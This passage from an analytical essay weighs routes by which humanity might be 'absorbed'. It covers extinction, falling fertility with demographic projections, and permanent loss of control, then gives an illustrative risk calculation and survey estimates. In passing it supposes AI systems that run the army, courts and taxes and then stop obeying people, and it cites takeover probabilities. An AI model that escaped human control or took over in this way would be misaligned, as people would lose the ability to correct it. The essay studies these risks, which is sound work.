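Even then, some people would be hard to reach. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extinction needs a separate argument, since people live all over the world, depend on infrastructure to different degrees and can adapt. Evidence that AI could wreck the world economy doesn't show that it would kill the last survivors. If payment systems and supermarkets failed, an Amish farmer would be much better placed than a banker in Singapore. For humans to go extinct, something would also have to take the farmer's land or stop food from growing there. Automated companies that wanted every field for solar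 panels might do so, but by then the danger would look more like a takeover than absorption.

### A population that dwindles

A population can also disappear without anyone dying early, if people have too few children. Demographers track this with the total fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have over her life at a given year's birth rates. Rich countries need a rate of about 2.1 to keep their populations steady without immigration. The world needs about 2.2, according to Deseret News (2024), partly because more children die young in poor countries.

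The United Nations (2024) put the world's fertility rate at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. It projected that the population would peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to the think tank IISD. In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick (2026) estimate that the rate has probably fallen below replacement for the first time in history. They fitted a model to data from 236 countries since 1950 and found that 219 had a downward trend of their own, with none levelling off. They project that the population will peak in 2056 at about 9 billion, as Red Star News (2026) reports. The two estimates of the present rate are close, but they are so near replacement that a small overcount of births, which Fernández-Villaverde suspects in the UN's figures, is enough to change whether the world is above or below it.

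In *After the Spike*, the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso (2025) ask what would happen if the whole world had the American fertility rate of about 1.6 children per woman. According to an extract in Literary Hub, the population could fall from a peak of 10 billion to below 2 billion within 300 years. About 120 billion people have been born so far, and fewer than 30 billion would follow, so four-fifths of all human births would already have happened.

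The arithmetic is simple. Parents have slightly more boys than girls, and a few children die young, so 100 women need about 205 children to replace themselves. At a rate of 1.6 they have 160, and each generation is about 78% as large as the last (1.6 ÷ 2.05 ≈ 0.78). Seven generations of this reduce 10 billion people to

10 × 0.78⁷ ≈ 1.8 billion.

If a generation takes 30 years, that is 210 years of steady decline. Reaching 10,000 people would take about 56 generations, or nearly 1,700 years. Spears and Geruso think something would end this steady decline before then, perhaps a disaster that a larger population would have survived, or a fall into poverty that pushed birth rates up again.

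*With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023) uses 10 million births a year as a rough marker of danger. There were about 140 million births worldwide in 2022. The table shows when annual births would fall below 10 million at different long-run fertility rates.

| Long-run rate | Place with a similar rate in 2023 | Births fall below 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 2445 |
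| 1.5 | Europe | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 2280 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 2270 |

They admit that the marker is arbitrary. They worry that a smaller world would have fewer scientists and engineers and a less specialised economy, and so less protection against threats such as pandemics. But they also say that only about 5 million people were alive 10,000 years ago, and the species survived. Those people did not face engineered viruses, so their survival is only partly reassuring.

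The campaign group Population Matters (2025) objects that such scenarios describe what would happen if fertility stayed low, without predicting that it will, and that the UN's projections stop at 2100. Work by the research institute IIASA shows how much the results depend on the fertility assumed. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) reports a central scenario of about 4.2 billion people in 2300, but the other scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion.

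### Whether modern economic life is the cause

A shrinking population counts as a harm of absorption only if the systems people live in keep them from having children. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect that they do. They blame "modernity itself", by which they mean a society of large organisations and formal credentials that raises the cost of having a third child and lowers the cost of having none. They call this a conjecture, which they reached after finding that none of the usual explanations fitted the pattern.

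Kearney and Levine (2026), in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, put more weight on what people want. They cite a 2023 survey in which 71% of American adults said an enjoyable career was very or extremely important for a fulfilling life, while 26% said the same of having children. Money seems to matter less. On the evidence they review, a payment worth a tenth of household income would raise the American fertility rate from 1.62 to 1.69 at most.

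The UN's agency for reproductive health disagrees. UNFPA (2025) surveyed people in 14 countries and reported that one in five expected not to have the number of children they wanted. More than half named economic obstacles. These findings can be reconciled with the view UNFPA disputes, because someone can sincerely want two children and still put a career first whenever the two goals conflict.

If UNFPA is right, economic systems are keeping many people from something they want, which is close to what pessimists mean by absorption. Kearney and Levine's account is harder to classify, because people may have gained the freedom to live as they like, or they may have learned to want the lives that suit their employers. A survey of what people value can't distinguish a free choice from an adaptive preference.

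The historical record is evidence against blaming modern employers alone for falling fertility. Fertility in France began falling in the 1700s, when the country had few factories. Among rich countries, those where more women have jobs no longer have lower birth rates. Pielke (2025) quotes Fernández-Villaverde's observation that fertility is falling in secular and religious societies and in booming and stagnant economies, and that Colombia, Iran and Turkey now have lower rates than the United States. "Modernity" is a broad enough explanation to cover all these places, but its breadth makes it hard to test.

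### Whether low fertility will last

The best evidence that low fertility will persist is that no country has clearly escaped it. Spears and Geruso found 26 countries with good records where women's average lifetime births had at some point fallen below 1.9. None of these countries has since returned to an average that would stabilise its population. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, add that government incentives can change the number of births in a given year without having much effect on how many children women eventually have.

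That record is weaker evidence than 26 failures out of 26 suggests. Demographers have to wait until women are about 45 to count their lifetime births, so the record covers only a few decades. The countries also influence one another through trade, television and schooling, so they amount to fewer than 26 independent tests.

Groups with large families could also reverse the decline. If the Amish kept growing at their present rate, there would be a billion of them by around 2260. Geruso and Spears doubt that any such group could reverse it. Fertility has been falling in high-fertility groups too, many children leave them, and the customs that hold a small community together may not work for hundreds of millions of people. They are probably right that nobody should count on these groups. But extending Amish growth to 2260 is no more speculative than extending American birth rates to 2445.

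The economists Bloom, Kuhn and Prettner (2025), in *The Debate over Falling Fertility*, think a smaller population could either threaten progress or lead to better lives. Centuries of decline are likely enough to deserve attention, but extinction from falling population is a remote possibility, because it would take so long and because a government that needs workers and taxpayers has a strong motive to find a remedy. That motive would weaken if AI did the work and produced the revenue.

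### Losing influence for good

On the third route, people might be numerous, healthy and rich but unable to change the direction of their civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people's agency on a scale from 0, for no meaningful influence, to 1, for strong influence. They separately define the probability that people will never regain their influence, given some dangerous process such as handing more and more decisions to AI. They give no figures for either.

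How much influence people have now does not determine whether they could regain it after losing it. Danes under German occupation in 1943 had little say in how the occupiers ruled them, but good prospects of recovering it, because Germany was losing the war. In a rich democracy that had just given its army, courts and tax collection to AI systems that nobody knew how to replace, citizens could still get most of what they voted for. But if the systems stopped obeying them, they might have no way to regain control. A measure of present influence would rank this country far above occupied Denmark without accounting for that danger.

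Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that a long loss is different from a permanent one. Evidence that people have failed to recover by a certain date does not show that they never will. Anyone who claims the loss is permanent has to explain why no realistic way to recover remains.

### What creates lock-in and what undoes it

Lock-in is a situation that people can no longer realistically reverse. Dependence can create it, as when Butler's Erewhonians had too many people to feed without steam power. Mutual expectation can also create it, when everyone would like to stop but anyone who stopped alone would lose too much. The absence of outsiders makes both worse. East Germans could compare their lives with West Germans' and flee to join them, but people under a single world government would have no other country to learn from or flee to.

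Expectations can change quickly once people find a way to act together. For centuries, Chinese families bound their daughters' feet because they feared that no one would marry a girl with unbound feet. The political scientist Gerry Mackie described in 1996 how reformers set up associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The pledge worked because it ensured that there were husbands for girls with unbound feet. In one conservative rural district, footbinding went from almost universal to extinct in about 30 years.

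Lock-in also breaks down because people die. Spain held free elections in 1977, less than two years after Francisco Franco died, and each new generation has to learn its place from scratch. Rulers can also lose power when they lose a war or when their guards refuse to shoot.

AI could weaken these protections. A government could store its aims in software that doesn't age as people do, copy them exactly and enforce them with machines that never refuse orders. But software breaks and goes out of date, and its owners have rivals.

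Even a small chance of escape matters over a long period. If people had a 10% chance of escaping in each century, the arrangement would have about a 35% chance of lasting 1,000 years (0.9¹⁰) and only about a 0.5% chance of lasting 5,000 (0.9⁵⁰). A pessimist therefore has to argue that the chance of escape would keep shrinking towards zero, for example because surveillance improves while people forget how to run things themselves. A thousand years of servitude would still be appalling, even if it ended.

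### An illustrative calculation

Absorption becomes an existential catastrophe by the third route if the pressure to absorb people continues, correction fails, the resulting loss is grave, and the loss is permanent. Multiplying the probabilities of these four steps gives the overall risk, provided each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The figures below are invented.

| | Pessimist | Optimist | Pessimist's figure ÷ optimist's |
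|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure continues | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Correction fails | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| The loss is grave | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| The loss is permanent | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| All four | 18.9% | 0.3% | 63 |

The pessimist's estimate of the risk is 63 times the optimist's, although they never differ by more than a factor of five on any one step. Permanence and correction together account for a factor of 15, and the other two steps for a factor of 4.2. Adopting the pessimist's figures for permanence and correction would raise the optimist's estimate from 0.3% to 4.5%, while adopting only the other two would raise it to about 1.3%. With these inputs, the two would learn most by studying whether people can still correct harmful systems and whether they could recover if correction failed.

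Someone who finds both sets of figures equally believable should put the risk at 9.6%, the average of the two results. Averaging each row first and then multiplying gives only 4.2%, which is too low because it treats the steps as unrelated. If correction fails, recovery is probably also hard.

### Published estimates

Published estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe seldom separate a slow loss of control from a sudden one. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely the same outcome was to result specifically from a human inability to control AI, and the median was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the wording of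 the question evidently affected the answers.

A 2021 survey by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett came closer to asking about the slow version. They contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely various scenarios were to have caused it. One was Christiano's slow route, in which AI pursues only what people can measure. The researchers disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely. Because the question assumed a catastrophe, their answers don't measure how likely one is.

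In 2023, Christiano gave personal estimates of a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He apparently saw much danger outside takeover, but that danger includes war and misuse as well as a slow loss of control. He also warned that his numbers changed from day to day. None of these figures can confirm the 18.9% or the 0.3%, because they concern AI rather than social systems in general and most rest on little more than intuition.

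### Whether contented descendants would be a loss

The third step in the calculation, whether the loss is grave, depends on ethics as well as evidence. Our descendants might live happily as parts of a vast system, with minds quite different from ours. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, an essay on his blog The Intrinsic Perspective, that this could still be a horror. He thinks people who care about the far future should care as much about keeping humanity human as about preventing extinction.

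Hoel proposes a "Shakespeare Test", which a future passes if its civilisation still reflects something of Shakespeare's work and its people can still appreciate the plays. Hoel reasons that if they can't, love, rivalry and the bond between parents and children must have changed beyond recognition. *Brave New World* contains a similar test. When Helmholtz Watson, one of the most gifted men in the World State, hears *Romeo and Juliet*, he bursts out laughing at the idea of parents forcing a daughter to marry.

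Hoel thinks group minds fail the test too. Danaher and Petersen count a hivemind among the desirable futures, but Hoel points out that a person's neurons have no consciousness of their own. People who became the neurons of a larger mind might lose their consciousness, which he compares to the murder of billions.

Hoel says that we cannot judge a truly inhuman society by human ethics, any more than we can judge lions that way. This weakens his argument, because it means we can't condemn such a society either. He could make the weaker claim that people are entitled to prefer a future they can recognise, without having to prove that any other would be worse. Hoel also concedes that what counts as human is subjective. A medieval monk might have found a modern city inhuman, but few of its residents would agree.

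A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten takes the opposite view. If other creatures feel joy overall, the commenter sees no reason to judge them because their joy doesn't come from anything we would call art, and compares doing so to valuing someone who reads genre novels less than someone who reads great literature. Other readers replied that this view would make "wireheading" acceptable, meaning stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly and doing nothing else. One of them argued that joy is a measurement of the good, not the good itself, so filling the universe with joy alone would be like seeing a finger that points at friendship, learning and play, and making a quadrillion fingers.

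The commenter would accept wireheading if the joy were real. Most people probably would not, which partly supports Hoel, but they can reject wireheading without accepting the Shakespeare Test. Descendants with strange minds might still have friends, solve problems and care about the truth. Whether they could examine and change their way of life, as Huxley's citizens cannot, would matter more than how strange their minds were.

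This disagreement can greatly change the calculated risk. If the pessimist lowered the chance that the loss would be grave to 0.1, because absorbed descendants would probably flourish, the risk would fall from 18.9% to 2.7%. But Hoel and the commenter would agree that a future run by machines that feel nothing would be a loss. Hoel calls it the extinction of the light of consciousness, and for the commenter it would contain no joy to count.
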